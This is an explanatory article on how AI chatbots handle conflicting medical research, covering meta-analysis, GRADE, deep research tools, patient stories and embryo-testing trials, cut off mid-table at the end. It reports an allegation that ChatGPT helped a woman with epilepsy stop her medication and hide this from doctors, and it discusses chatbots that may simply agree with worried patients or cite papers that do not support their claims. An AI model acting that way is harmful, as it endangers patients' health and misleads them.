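# Using AI chatbots to weigh conflicting medical research for personal health decisions

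## Weighing conflicting studies and how chatbots do it

General-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read medical studies and answer questions about them in ordinary language. People facing hard treatment choices, such as whether to pay for an add-on to fertility treatment or when to start treating a cancer, now ask chatbots what the research means for them. The studies often disagree, and a summary of each one is then little help because the person still has to know why they differ and which to believe.

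Since the 1990s, medicine has had a method for weighing conflicting studies, called evidence-based medicine. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era*, describe it as a response to overload, as clinicians faced more than two million new biomedical articles a year. The method gave them explicit rules for judging the quality of a study, and specialist teams who turned the studies into guidelines. This work is so slow that a review can be out of date on the day it appears, and guidelines can trail new findings by years. A chatbot takes only seconds or minutes to produce something that looks similar.

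### Why studies of the same treatment disagree

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. In an observational study, researchers compare groups whose treatments they did not assign, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. Two studies of either kind can reach opposite conclusions even if no one made a mistake.

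Chance alone can make studies conflict. Suppose a drug truly raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom take it. In more than a quarter of those trials, people on the drug will recover at a lower rate than those not taking it. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of medical research, distinguishes this random error (imprecision) from bias, which is systematic error. If researchers repeat a study many times and average the results, the random errors cancel out but the bias remains. For the same reason, a larger trial reduces only random error.

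Studies also enrol different patients, and a result that is correct for one group can be misleading for another. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, gives the example of surgery on a narrowed artery in the neck. The operation helps people who have had symptoms and whose artery has narrowed by 70% to 99%, but it appears to harm people with no symptoms and less than 30% narrowing.

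Studies can also conflict because researchers count different things. One cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, and another whether patients live longer. Even studies that measure the same outcome can use different denominators. If 100 women start fertility treatment, 60 have an embryo transferred and 30 have a baby, the success rate is 30% per woman and 50% per transfer. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them matters a good deal in the dispute over testing embryos before transfer. Relative and absolute effects cause similar confusion. As Schünemann and colleagues point out, a treatment that cuts risk by a quarter lowers an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%. The relative effect is the same, but the absolute reduction is 20 percentage points in the first case and five in the second.

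Observational studies are prone to confounding, in which something other than the treatment affects both who gets it and how they fare. For example, if surgeons operate mainly on patients who are fit enough for an operation, those patients will tend to live longer even if the surgery does nothing. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age.

Some study results are never published, or are published in altered form. The textbook chapter *Results of the meta-analysis* describes work by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues on 122 randomised trials, which found that half of the outcomes on benefit and 65% of those on harm were incompletely reported. In 62% of the trials, the main outcome had changed between the original plan and the published paper. The chapter also describes a study of 42 pooled analyses, in which adding unpublished data held by the US drug regulator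 changed the estimate of benefit in 93% of cases. Some estimates rose and others fell, so a reader cannot correct for missing data by lowering every published result by a fixed amount.

Funding is also linked to a study's conclusions. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, a review of 75 studies of research methods found favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often in industry-funded research as in other research (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a treatment, 67% of industry-funded ones would. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covered only highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures probably overstate the share among sponsored trials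 generally, since positive results attract citations. They also don't prove manipulation, because a company has good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. But industry funding is a fair reason to look harder at a trial's design, particularly at what the researchers compared the drug with.

### Combining results and judging them

A systematic review is the standard way to deal with conflicting studies. Reviewers search for all the studies on a question by a stated method, judge their quality and combine their findings. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers may also do a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results into one estimate.

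The pooling itself is simple arithmetic. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describe the common method as a weighted average. Each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, a number that measures how far chance could have moved the result. Take two invented trials of the same treatment:

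| | Benefit (percentage points) | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 10 | 5 | 1/25 = 0.04 | 20% |
| Trial B | 0 | 2.5 | 1/6.25 = 0.16 | 80% |
| Pooled | 2 | 2.24 | 0.20 | 100% |

Trial B's standard error is half as large as Trial A's, so it gets four times the weight. The pooled benefit is (10 × 0.04 + 0 × 0.16) / 0.20, or 2 points. Its standard error is the square root of 1/0.20, about 2.24, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −2.4 to 6.4. A simple average would give 5 points, because it treats the two trials as equally informative.

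Counting trials gives a less useful answer than pooling them. Trial A's interval runs from 0.2 to 19.8 and excludes zero, so it counts as a success, while Trial B's runs from −4.9 to 4.9 and includes zero, so it counts as a failure. The verdict is "mixed", which is true but almost useless. From the pooled result, a patient can learn that the benefit is probably small, could be nothing, and is unlikely to be 10 points. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this kind of counting unacceptable. If two studies find exactly the same effect but only one is large enough to reach statistical significance, the count will show a disagreement that does not exist. They also warn that people can use this method without noticing, through phrases like "most studies found", which can also appear in chatbot answers.

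Pooling involves judgement as well as arithmetic. The calculation above assumes that both trials estimate the same effect and differ only by chance. That is possible, since chance would produce a gap this wide about 7 times in 100, but the patients or the dose may also have differed. The usual alternative, a random-effects analysis, assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and gives small studies relatively more weight. For these two trials, one standard version estimates a benefit of about 4 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 13.7. Deeks and colleagues caution that two trials are too few to estimate the variation well. They add that when results point in different directions, an average may mislead and it may be better not to pool them.

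The weights also don't reflect how well a study was done, so a huge, badly run study would dominate the average because its standard error is small. Reviewers therefore assess each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. For randomised trials, Schünemann and colleagues list the main flaws: treatment assignments that were not truly random, staff who could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, patients or assessors who knew which treatment each patient was getting, heavy loss of participants, and selective reporting of outcomes.

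Most large health organisations, including the World Health Organization, then summarise their trust in the whole body of evidence with a system called GRADE. It has four levels, which Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) defines by how far the truth may lie from the estimate:

| Certainty | Where the true effect lies |
|---|---|
| High | Close to the estimate |
| Moderate | Probably close, though it could be substantially different |
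| Low | Possibly substantially different |
| Very low | Probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low one because of confounding and related problems. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, unexplained inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies concern somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes), imprecision, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise it, usually for observational evidence, when the effect is very large, when larger doses have larger effects, or when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller.

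The rating applies to one outcome at a time, so someone asking whether the evidence for a treatment is good needs to specify the outcome. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty is high for blood clots without symptoms, where stockings cut the risk from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 for low-risk travellers. It is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the confidence interval includes no difference. It is low for swelling, because the researchers used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the assessment.

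### Three ways a chatbot can answer

A chatbot is a product built on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to capture patterns in the text, but it does not give the model a library of documents to search.

A chatbot can answer most quickly from its training alone, without looking up sources, but the answer then depends on what its training data included and when that data ends. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model five times for three key trials of a class of immunotherapy drugs in lung cancer. Of the 107 facts they checked, 105 were correct, and they could trace every reference. The choice of trials was less consistent.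 GPT-4o named one well-known trial in all five runs and another in only two, and the three models favoured different sets. This is a serious weakness when studies conflict, because a person could ask the same question twice and get accurate answers based on different trials.

The other danger is that chatbots can rely on outdated knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and scored them against both the outdated and the latest answers. Llama 3.3, an open model, had the largest gap in favour of the latest answers, at only 7.4 points.

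The second way is retrieval, in which the software first searches for documents, such as study abstracts, and gives them to the model to base its answer on. This deals directly with outdated knowledge and invented references. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison in which retrieval systems gave usable answers to 48% of questions for which evidence existed, against under 5% for general-purpose models without retrieval. But a single search returns only a handful of top-ranked documents, and a negative trial may not be among them. In *Deep Research Agents*, Wong, Ong and colleagues also mention snippets taken out of context, heavy dependence on papers that are free to read, and rankings that no outsider can inspect. Retrieval can also supply a badly biased study as easily as a good one, so the model still has to tell them apart.

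The third way is a "deep research" run, which Wong and colleagues break into six steps: plan, search, retrieve, read, synthesise and cite. The software may begin by asking the user to clarify the question. It then searches repeatedly, using what it has read to decide what to look for next, and after 5 to 30 minutes returns a structured report with references. More searching means better coverage, but each step can still fail:

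- A plan that adopts the user's framing ("evidence that this treatment works") will steer every search that follows.
- The search can miss studies. In a test in radiology, these tools found mostly relevant papers but overlooked a fair number.
- At the reading step, the model can misreport a result or swap one outcome for another.
- Synthesis can give a weak study too much weight, or amount to counting trials. In a 2025-era comparison with a published review, none of the tools could carry out a genuine meta-analysis.
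- Citations can be false, or real and irrelevant.

The last problem is the best documented. Wong and colleagues describe a test by Keplinger and colleagues, who had several deep research tools write a review on a dermatology topic. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct, while roughly half of those from Google's and Perplexity's tools had fake authors or titles. More worrying for a patient, over half of the cited statements from OpenAI's tool contained a subtle error about the source. A patient who opened the link only to confirm that the paper existed would miss such an error. However, when Wong and colleagues ran their own example on cancer biomarkers, every citation was correct.

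Wu and colleagues consider models already useful for the early steps but unreliable for appraising evidence. That seems broadly fair for the systems tested so far, though models can be unreliable in the early steps too. Wu and colleagues note that models screen full papers almost as accurately as humans when most of the papers are relevant, but much less accurately when relevant and irrelevant papers are equally common.

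A chatbot's answer has to meet five requirements. It should be dispassionate, changing when the evidence or the person's relevant facts change, but not with the asker's wording, hopes or persistence. It should report each study correctly, including who took part and what the researchers measured. It should give strong studies more weight than weak ones. It should be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often such statements prove right. Finally, it should fit the person, who may differ from the people in the trials and may value the possible outcomes differently from someone else with the same diagnosis. No human adviser meets all five requirements perfectly, so a chatbot's answer should be compared with the advice the person would otherwise get.

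### Reading tests of older models

Much of the published evidence on these requirements concerns models that people no longer use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 medical papers. Where a paper named its models, the average time from the release of the newest model it named to the paper's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026.

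The most rigorous studies tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point to the choice of model, rather than the slowness of trials, as the reason. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although only 22 trials fell in that group. Half of the trials did not specify which version they had tested.

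*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in 18,574 papers, in medicine and other fields, trailed the best available models in ability. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the median paper's models scored about 10 points below the best model available at the time of testing. That is somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had to estimate the testing date for most papers; in the 746 that gave one, the gap was 3.5 points. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, but only 21% of the full papers on such models disclosed whether that feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

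Iacono (2026) suggests in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that how long a result stays useful depends on the kind of claim. Accuracy scores and rankings become outdated fastest. For instance, OpenAI reported about 45% fewer factual errors for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o on questions answered with web search. Patterns of error may stay relevant longer than the scores, because a newer model can make the same kind of mistake less often. Findings about people, such as how much they trust an answer, tend to last longest, though they also depend partly on the product.

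A score from an old model is best read as describing that model, with those settings, on that date. It will often understate how well the best current systems perform, but less so for smaller models on free plans. A newer model may still have the same faults. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Keplinger's figures don't measure how often current tools invent references, but they do show that newer tools should be tested for citing real papers in support of findings those papers don't contain.

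## How people use chatbots to choose treatments

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Among all adults, 19% had used it to understand and compare treatment options for physical health, which would be about 50 million people, and 10% had done so for mental health.

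A larger survey in June, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, covered 3,488 adults. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% used them for information about treatments. The treatment question, whose exact wording appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), was broad enough to include people looking up the side effects of a drug they already take.

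OpenAI's figures are global and much larger. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, and that over 40 million people asked about it every day. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from the same month, reported that 230 million people a week asked health and wellness questions. By July that number had passed 300 million, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These totals include questions about exercise routines and lab results, and OpenAI doesn't say how many concern a choice of treatment.

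*40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, in Fierce Healthcare, reports on an OpenAI survey of Americans. Three in five adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months, and 44% of those, or about 26% of all adults, had used it to understand treatment options.

| Survey | Period | Any health use | Use for treatments | Wording on treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
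| KFF, early 2026 | Past year | 32% | 19% | Understand and compare options (physical health) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | "Ever" | 34% | 22% | Get information |
| OpenAI, reported January 2026 | Past three months | About 60% | About 26% | Understand options |

OpenAI's estimate of overall use is nearly double those from KFF and Pew, although it covers the shortest definite period. The KFF and Pew estimates are safer to rely on because neither organization has a product to sell. None of these questions was about conflicting studies, so the number of people who ask a chatbot to settle a disagreement in the research is unknown, but probably much smaller.

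The share of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years, according to a second poll by KFF (2026), published in June. But the polling company YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first, and 80% of respondents in KFF's March poll had sought health advice from a professional in the past year. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider about it.

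Some people use chatbots for health questions because seeing a doctor is not a realistic option. About one in five AI health users told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they used AI, and nearly as many cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. About a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave cost as a major reason.

### What the new health products are for

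Technology companies have started to build products for this demand. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) describes five. Verily, a sister company of Google, launched Verily Me in late 2025. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic followed in January 2026, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. All five can use a person's medical records to explain results and answer questions. They differ mainly in how directly they connect users with clinicians. Amazon's assistant can book an appointment at the company's own clinics, and Verily has licensed providers who review users' records and make recommendations. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have to find a doctor themselves.

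OpenAI opened its health feature to US adults on all its main plans in July. It says the feature is for "supporting, not replacing" medical care, and tells people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with a provider. But it also advertises that its paid model can help users consider the factors across options a doctor has discussed, which amounts to helping them choose a treatment.

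A chatbot's stated purpose has limited influence on how people use it, partly because many never open the health section. When OpenAI tested a separate space for health, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. The company then let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with permission.

### Joe Riley and the treatment he put off

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, delayed cancer treatment for about a year based on research he had done with AI. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI's limits, described this in *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026). The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a syndicated New York Times report, adds interviews with the oncologist and an account from one of the researchers whose work the AI had cited.

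Riley had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a cancer of the white blood cells that often grows slowly. Under the widely used criteria that the International Workshop on Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia published in 2018, people with early disease and no symptoms have regular check-ups instead of treatment, even if their white cell count is high. In randomised trials of older chemotherapy and, later, the newer drug ibrutinib, people who started treatment early did not live longer than those who waited.

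The advice changes once the disease becomes active. Signs of this include:

- worsening anaemia or a falling platelet count, because the cancer is crowding out the bone marrow
- a spleen or lymph nodes that are very large, growing or painful
- a white cell count that rises by half in two months or doubles in under six
- severe fatigue, heavy weight loss, or weeks of fever or night sweats with no infection to explain them

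The statement "this leukaemia often needs no treatment yet" is correct in general but can be dangerously wrong for a particular patient. Riley told his family that treatment wasn't urgent, which would have sounded reasonable to anyone who looked up the disease.

In August 2024 Riley had just finished radiation for an early lung cancer, and his leukaemia symptoms had grown worse, with chills, muscle pain and exhaustion. His oncologist, Eddie Marzbani of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, now told him it was time to start treatment with two drugs, venetoclax and obinutuzumab. The published accounts don't give Riley's blood counts, so an outsider can't check the decision against the criteria for starting treatment. Marzbani later wrote in his notes that "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones".

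Riley asked for time to think. At the next visit he was sure that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which CLL turns into an aggressive lymphoma, and that the proposed drugs would make it worse. Marzbani saw nothing in the symptoms, blood tests or scans to suggest it. Even if Riley had been right about the diagnosis, he would have needed urgent treatment, usually with a different regimen, because Richter's can kill within months.

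Marzbani did not know that Riley was asking several AI tools about his cancer. Riley's favourite was Perplexity, a search engine that retrieves web pages and writes an answer with citations. In the summer of 2025 Riley sent Marzbani a Perplexity report as evidence. Ben found the report and the doctor's warnings in his father's online medical record, and told his father that the report could be full of hallucinations, things the AI had made up. Riley texted back one of the cited papers with the words "Here is the 'hallucination'."

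The paper was real, but that didn't make Perplexity's report reliable. Ben emailed the report to two experts on Richter's whose research it cited. One, David Bond, found that the cited studies were only loosely related to the claims and that some percentages appeared to have no source. He could not recognise his own research in the summary. Both experts replied within hours and urged Riley to listen to his oncologist.

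Riley had published about 50 research articles, knew that AI makes mistakes, and often read the cited papers to see whether they matched what the chatbot said. His case shows why opening the source may not be enough. A reader without training in the field can confirm that a paper concerns Richter's and venetoclax but still miss that its patients or its question were different.

The experts' verdict did not persuade him. Months later, as his health failed, he agreed to the treatment Marzbani had recommended about a year earlier. It lowered his white cell count at once, but after a few infusions he felt too frail to continue and asked for a break. He died in December 2025, aged about 75, and the official causes of death included CLL.

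It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Ben believes that AI probably hastened his father's decline, and he writes that his father believed the Richter's theory because of Perplexity's answers. The evidence for that last point is thinner than for the rest. The report that the experts read reached Marzbani long after August 2024, and neither account identifies the answer that first convinced Riley. Riley had also distrusted medicine for decades, after an illness that no doctor could explain ended his career. Ben writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thinks it possible, even likely, that without AI his father would have found other research to justify refusing.

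It is also uncertain whether starting treatment on time would have saved Mr Riley, since he had kidney disease and a recent lung cancer. Perplexity told the New York Times that it was "deeply saddened by Mr Riley's loss" and remained committed to improving accuracy.

### When users say it helped

Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, is convinced that AI helped his family when his six-year-old son fell ill in October 2025. As Labenz recounts in *AI in the Cancer Journey*, the boy had bouts of severe pain that had usually passed by the time a doctor saw him. At a children's hospital in New Orleans, a blood test showed a very high level of an enzyme that dying cells release. The lab noted that the sample had begun to break down, which can cause a false reading. A second test gave the same result with the same note. The doctors told the family they had ruled out anything life-threatening.

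Labenz's son had Burkitt leukaemia, one of the fastest-growing cancers known. Labenz's wife had already thought of leukaemia, and Labenz believes the idea came partly from AI. Once home, he gathered the test results, and over the following weeks he used GPT-5 Pro, Claude and Gemini 3 to double-check the doctors' decisions and research treatments. About ten days into chemotherapy, the main tumour had shrunk by roughly 80% and the bone marrow was clear.

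That recovery is weak evidence that AI helped, since Burkitt leukaemia responds to chemotherapy better than almost any other cancer. If AI made a difference, it was probably by helping the parents press for answers sooner, which could matter a great deal with a cancer that can double in a day. The case also shows that people who don't consult a chatbot are sometimes left relying on a doctor's false reassurance.

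Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, told the story of his cancer treatment at an OpenAI event, recorded in OpenAI's *From Terminal to Turnaround* (2026). His osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer, returned after surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and his oncologist had no further standard treatment to suggest. Sijbrandij had more resources than almost any other patient. He left his job, paid for every test he could find and assembled a team led by the geneticist Jacob Stern. One test showed that his tumour was rich in a protein called FAP. A doctor in Germany had an experimental treatment that uses FAP to carry radiation to the tumour. After two rounds of it and an operation, he had no evidence of disease.

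Stern used AI mainly to read up on unfamiliar fields and run first analyses. When the team worried that Sijbrandij might be developing a blood disorder that can lead to leukaemia, an AI system searched the literature and analysed data from about 600,000 of his blood cells. This took half an hour and cost about $20. Stern did not trust the result "out of the box", and specialists then examined the question in more depth and ruled out the risk. AI probably saved the team time, but by Sijbrandij's account, the tumour test and the German doctor led to the treatment. He had also taken several immunotherapies, and he acknowledges that the team's explanation for his response is a guess.

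*What Using AI for My Mom's Cancer Taught Me* (Bailey, 2026) describes how John Bailey gave an AI assistant his mother's records when her cancer returned. He reports that it picked out a finding in a radiology report that a physician's assistant had missed, and that her doctors adopted a treatment it suggested for the side effects of chemotherapy. He also asked it for reports on her case from the standpoint of several different specialists. His mother was still in treatment when he wrote, and he does not claim that AI chose her treatment or changed its outcome.

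*Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes Peter Yang, who expected to use AI to research the possible return of his mother's breast cancer. He found it most useful for working out which referrals she needed and whom to call.

Flinn also describes a case that began much like Riley's. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, had a suspicious spot on a prostate scan, but a biopsy did not confirm cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. Granoff felt uneasy and gave ChatGPT his scans and biopsy chart. It replied that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area, and Granoff does have prostate cancer.

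Both men doubted their doctors, and both got an answer that supported the doubt. A chatbot that simply agreed with worried patients could have produced either conversation, so Granoff's suspicion proving right is weak evidence that ChatGPT had weighed his case well. Granoff's answer was useful because it was specific enough to check. Doctors can compare a biopsy chart with a scan and take another sample. Bailey's doctors could likewise reread the radiology report. Riley's theory could also be checked, but he kept to it after his oncologist and two experts rejected it.

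### The epilepsy lawsuit

On 27 October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over her death in February. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports their central claim, that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her anti-seizure medication and hide this from her doctors.

*Don't Tell the Doctor* (Guetta, 2026) reports that the parents also allege the chatbot encouraged her to continue after she began having seizures. She feared that the drug was making it hard to find words, and she had job interviews coming up. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the complaint's argument that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

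The family's law firm says the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of this, but it can also happen to people who take their medication. No court has yet tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). OpenAI says she used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that it has since improved how the chatbot handles sensitive and urgent situations. This response is relevant to the risk for users today, but it does not establish whether the earlier version contributed to her death.

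If the allegations are true, the failure differed from the one in Riley's case. The complaint describes a woman who faced a trade-off between side effects and seizure control, not a disagreement between studies. A doctor might have eased that trade-off with another drug or a different dose. Riley's oncologist at least saw the AI report and could argue with it.

### Why these stories can't be counted

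Whether people tell these stories depends partly on how they turned out. Labenz says he waited for good test results before recording his episode, and doubts he would have made it if his son's outlook had been worse. OpenAI hosted Sijbrandij's talk, and its July launch page carries a testimonial from a satisfied user. Stories of harm are selected too. Ben Riley was already writing about the dangers of AI when his father fell ill, and a family is unlikely to sue over advice that worked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* also covers his father's case, but its only source is Ben's essay, so it adds no independent evidence.

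The scale of use makes the problem worse. If answers seriously harmed one in a million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users and saved another one in a million from serious harm, each group would number 300 people a week. Either group could keep journalists supplied with stories, and readers couldn't tell from those stories if one group were ten times the size of the other. A well-documented case can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Riley's case, for example, shows how a patient could read the sources and still be misled.

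Surveys ask the people whose experience made no headlines as well. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report on more than 5,500 US adults whom Gallup surveyed in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days:

| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| More confidence when talking to a provider | 46% |
| Identified a health issue earlier | 22% |
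| Avoided unnecessary tests or procedures | 19% |
| Skipped a visit to a provider because of AI advice | 14% |
| Received advice they believed was unsafe | 11% |

Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit. That looks too high, because 14% of the quarter of adults who had used AI for health information is about nine million. Nine million would still be a lot of people, though some of those visits were surely unnecessary.

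Unlike the stories, these figures cover both good and bad experiences from the same group of users. But they record what people believed had happened, and no one checked whether the advice was sound. In the autumn of 2024, for example, Joe Riley could have honestly told a pollster that AI had helped him identify a serious problem early.

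## A fertility example: testing embryos before transfer

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to her womb. Many embryos have too many or too few chromosomes, a fault called aneuploidy, and most of these fail to implant or end in miscarriage. Clinics offer a test for this called PGT-A (preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy). Five or six days after fertilisation, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory checks their chromosomes. The clinic usually freezes the embryos in the meantime, then transfers one with a normal result.

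PGT-A is one of many "add-ons", optional extras that clinics sell alongside IVF. Some patients pay thousands for them, according to The Irish Times' *Study finds little evidence that ‘add-ons’ boost IVF odds* (2026), although the study's lead author, Sarah Lensen, says there isn't great evidence that most of them help people have a baby. Even so, the share of US IVF cycles that included genetic testing rose from 14% in 2014 to 44% in 2019, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024).

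A couple deciding whether to pay for embryo testing will find studies that seem to contradict each other. The test can only change which embryos the clinic transfers and in what order, not improve the embryos themselves. If the clinic would have transferred them all in time, a perfect test would spare the woman some failed transfers and miscarriages but would not raise her chance of eventually having a baby.

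In practice, testing can also lose viable embryos. *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)*, a guide from the UK fertility regulator, the HFEA, warns that the result may be wrong and that removing cells may damage the embryo. Clinics may also discard mosaic embryos, which have both normal and abnormal cells, though some would have become healthy babies.

### Success per transfer and success per woman

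Most of the apparent conflict comes from the denominator. In this invented example, 100 women start in each group and testing makes no difference to how many have a baby:

| | With testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women who start | 100 | 100 |
| Women who reach a transfer | 80 | 100 |
| Women who give birth | 45 | 45 |
| Success per transfer | 56% | 45% |
| Success per woman who starts | 45% | 45% |

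Twenty women in the tested group had no normal embryo, so they never had a transfer and aren't counted in the 56%. Similar women in the untested group had a transfer that failed, and they count as failures in the 45%. Testing had some value because it spared the 20 women a pointless transfer. But a clinic could truthfully advertise a success rate 11 points higher even though testing hadn't helped anyone have a baby.

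The STAR trial, published in 2019, shows the same pattern in real patients. According to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, researchers at 34 clinics randomised 661 women aged 25 to 40 who had at least two embryos suitable for testing. The main outcome was a pregnancy continuing at 20 weeks. The rate was 50% with testing and 46% without when counted per transfer, but 41.8% with testing and 43.5% without when counted per woman randomised. The order reversed because only 274 of the 330 women in the tested group reached a transfer, compared with 313 of 331 in the other group. Neither difference in pregnancy rates was statistically significant.

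### What the other trials found

STAR covered only the first transfer. A woman with several embryos can try again, so she also needs to know her chance of having a baby from all of them. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring this in a trial of 1,212 women at 14 fertility centres in China. The women were 20 to 37 years old, 29 on average, and each had at least three good embryos. The researchers chose three embryos per woman and allowed up to three transfers, one embryo at a time, within a year. In the tested group, 77.2% had a baby, compared with 81.8% in the untested group, a difference of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.0 to 9.2).

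The trial's design doesn't support the conclusion that testing prevents about one woman in 20 from having a baby. The women had about seven good embryos each, but the laboratories tested only three. About 30% of the tested embryos did not get a normal result, so women in the tested group had roughly two embryos to use, while the others had three. Outside a trial, a clinic would normally test all of a woman's embryos. When the researchers counted every conception within the year, including those from other embryos, 85.3% of the tested group and 82.5% of the untested group had a baby, a difference that chance could easily explain.

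The trial did find fewer miscarriages in the tested group, where 8.7% of pregnancies ended in miscarriage, compared with 12.6% in the untested group. For every 100 women who started, there were about 8 miscarriages with testing and 12 without.

*Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus no genetic testing*, a trial of 450 couples with severe male infertility, found that 60.4% of couples had a baby after up to three transfers with testing, compared with 60.9% without it.

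Older women have more abnormal embryos, so they should gain more from testing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine describes an early trial in women aged 38 to 41, which used an older technique that removes one cell on day three. Births per transfer were 52.9% with testing and 24.2% without, but only 68% of the tested women reached a transfer, compared with 95% of the others. Once the researchers included frozen transfers over the next six months, the birth rates were 37% and 33.3%, which were not significantly different.

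The most encouraging recent result comes from a small trial in London. In *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42*, Beebeejaun, Bakalova and colleagues (2025) randomised 100 women to two groups and, in one group, tested all the embryos that reached the right stage. After up to three transfers, 36 of the 50 women in the tested group had a baby, compared with 26 of the 50 in the other group. After adjustment for age and other differences, the odds of a birth were 2.26 times as high with testing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 5.60. The researchers designed the trial to find out whether a larger one was feasible. The university nevertheless headlined its press release *Genetic testing of IVF embryos helps women over 35 conceive faster*, and explained further down that the difference in births was not statistically significant.

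A much larger trial in the same age group, *Embryo selection by non-invasive preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed DNA that embryos had shed into the fluid around them instead of removing cells. After the first transfer cycle, 37.0% of the tested group and 35.5% of the untested group had a baby. Early miscarriage ended 18.0% of pregnancies in the tested group and 25.2% in the untested group. This method may be less accurate than testing cells, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about standard PGT-A.

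| Trial | Participants | Outcome per woman or couple | With testing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (2019) | 661 women aged 25–40 | Pregnancy at 20 weeks, first transfer | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,212 women aged 20–37 | Birth, up to three transfers | 77.2% | 81.8% |
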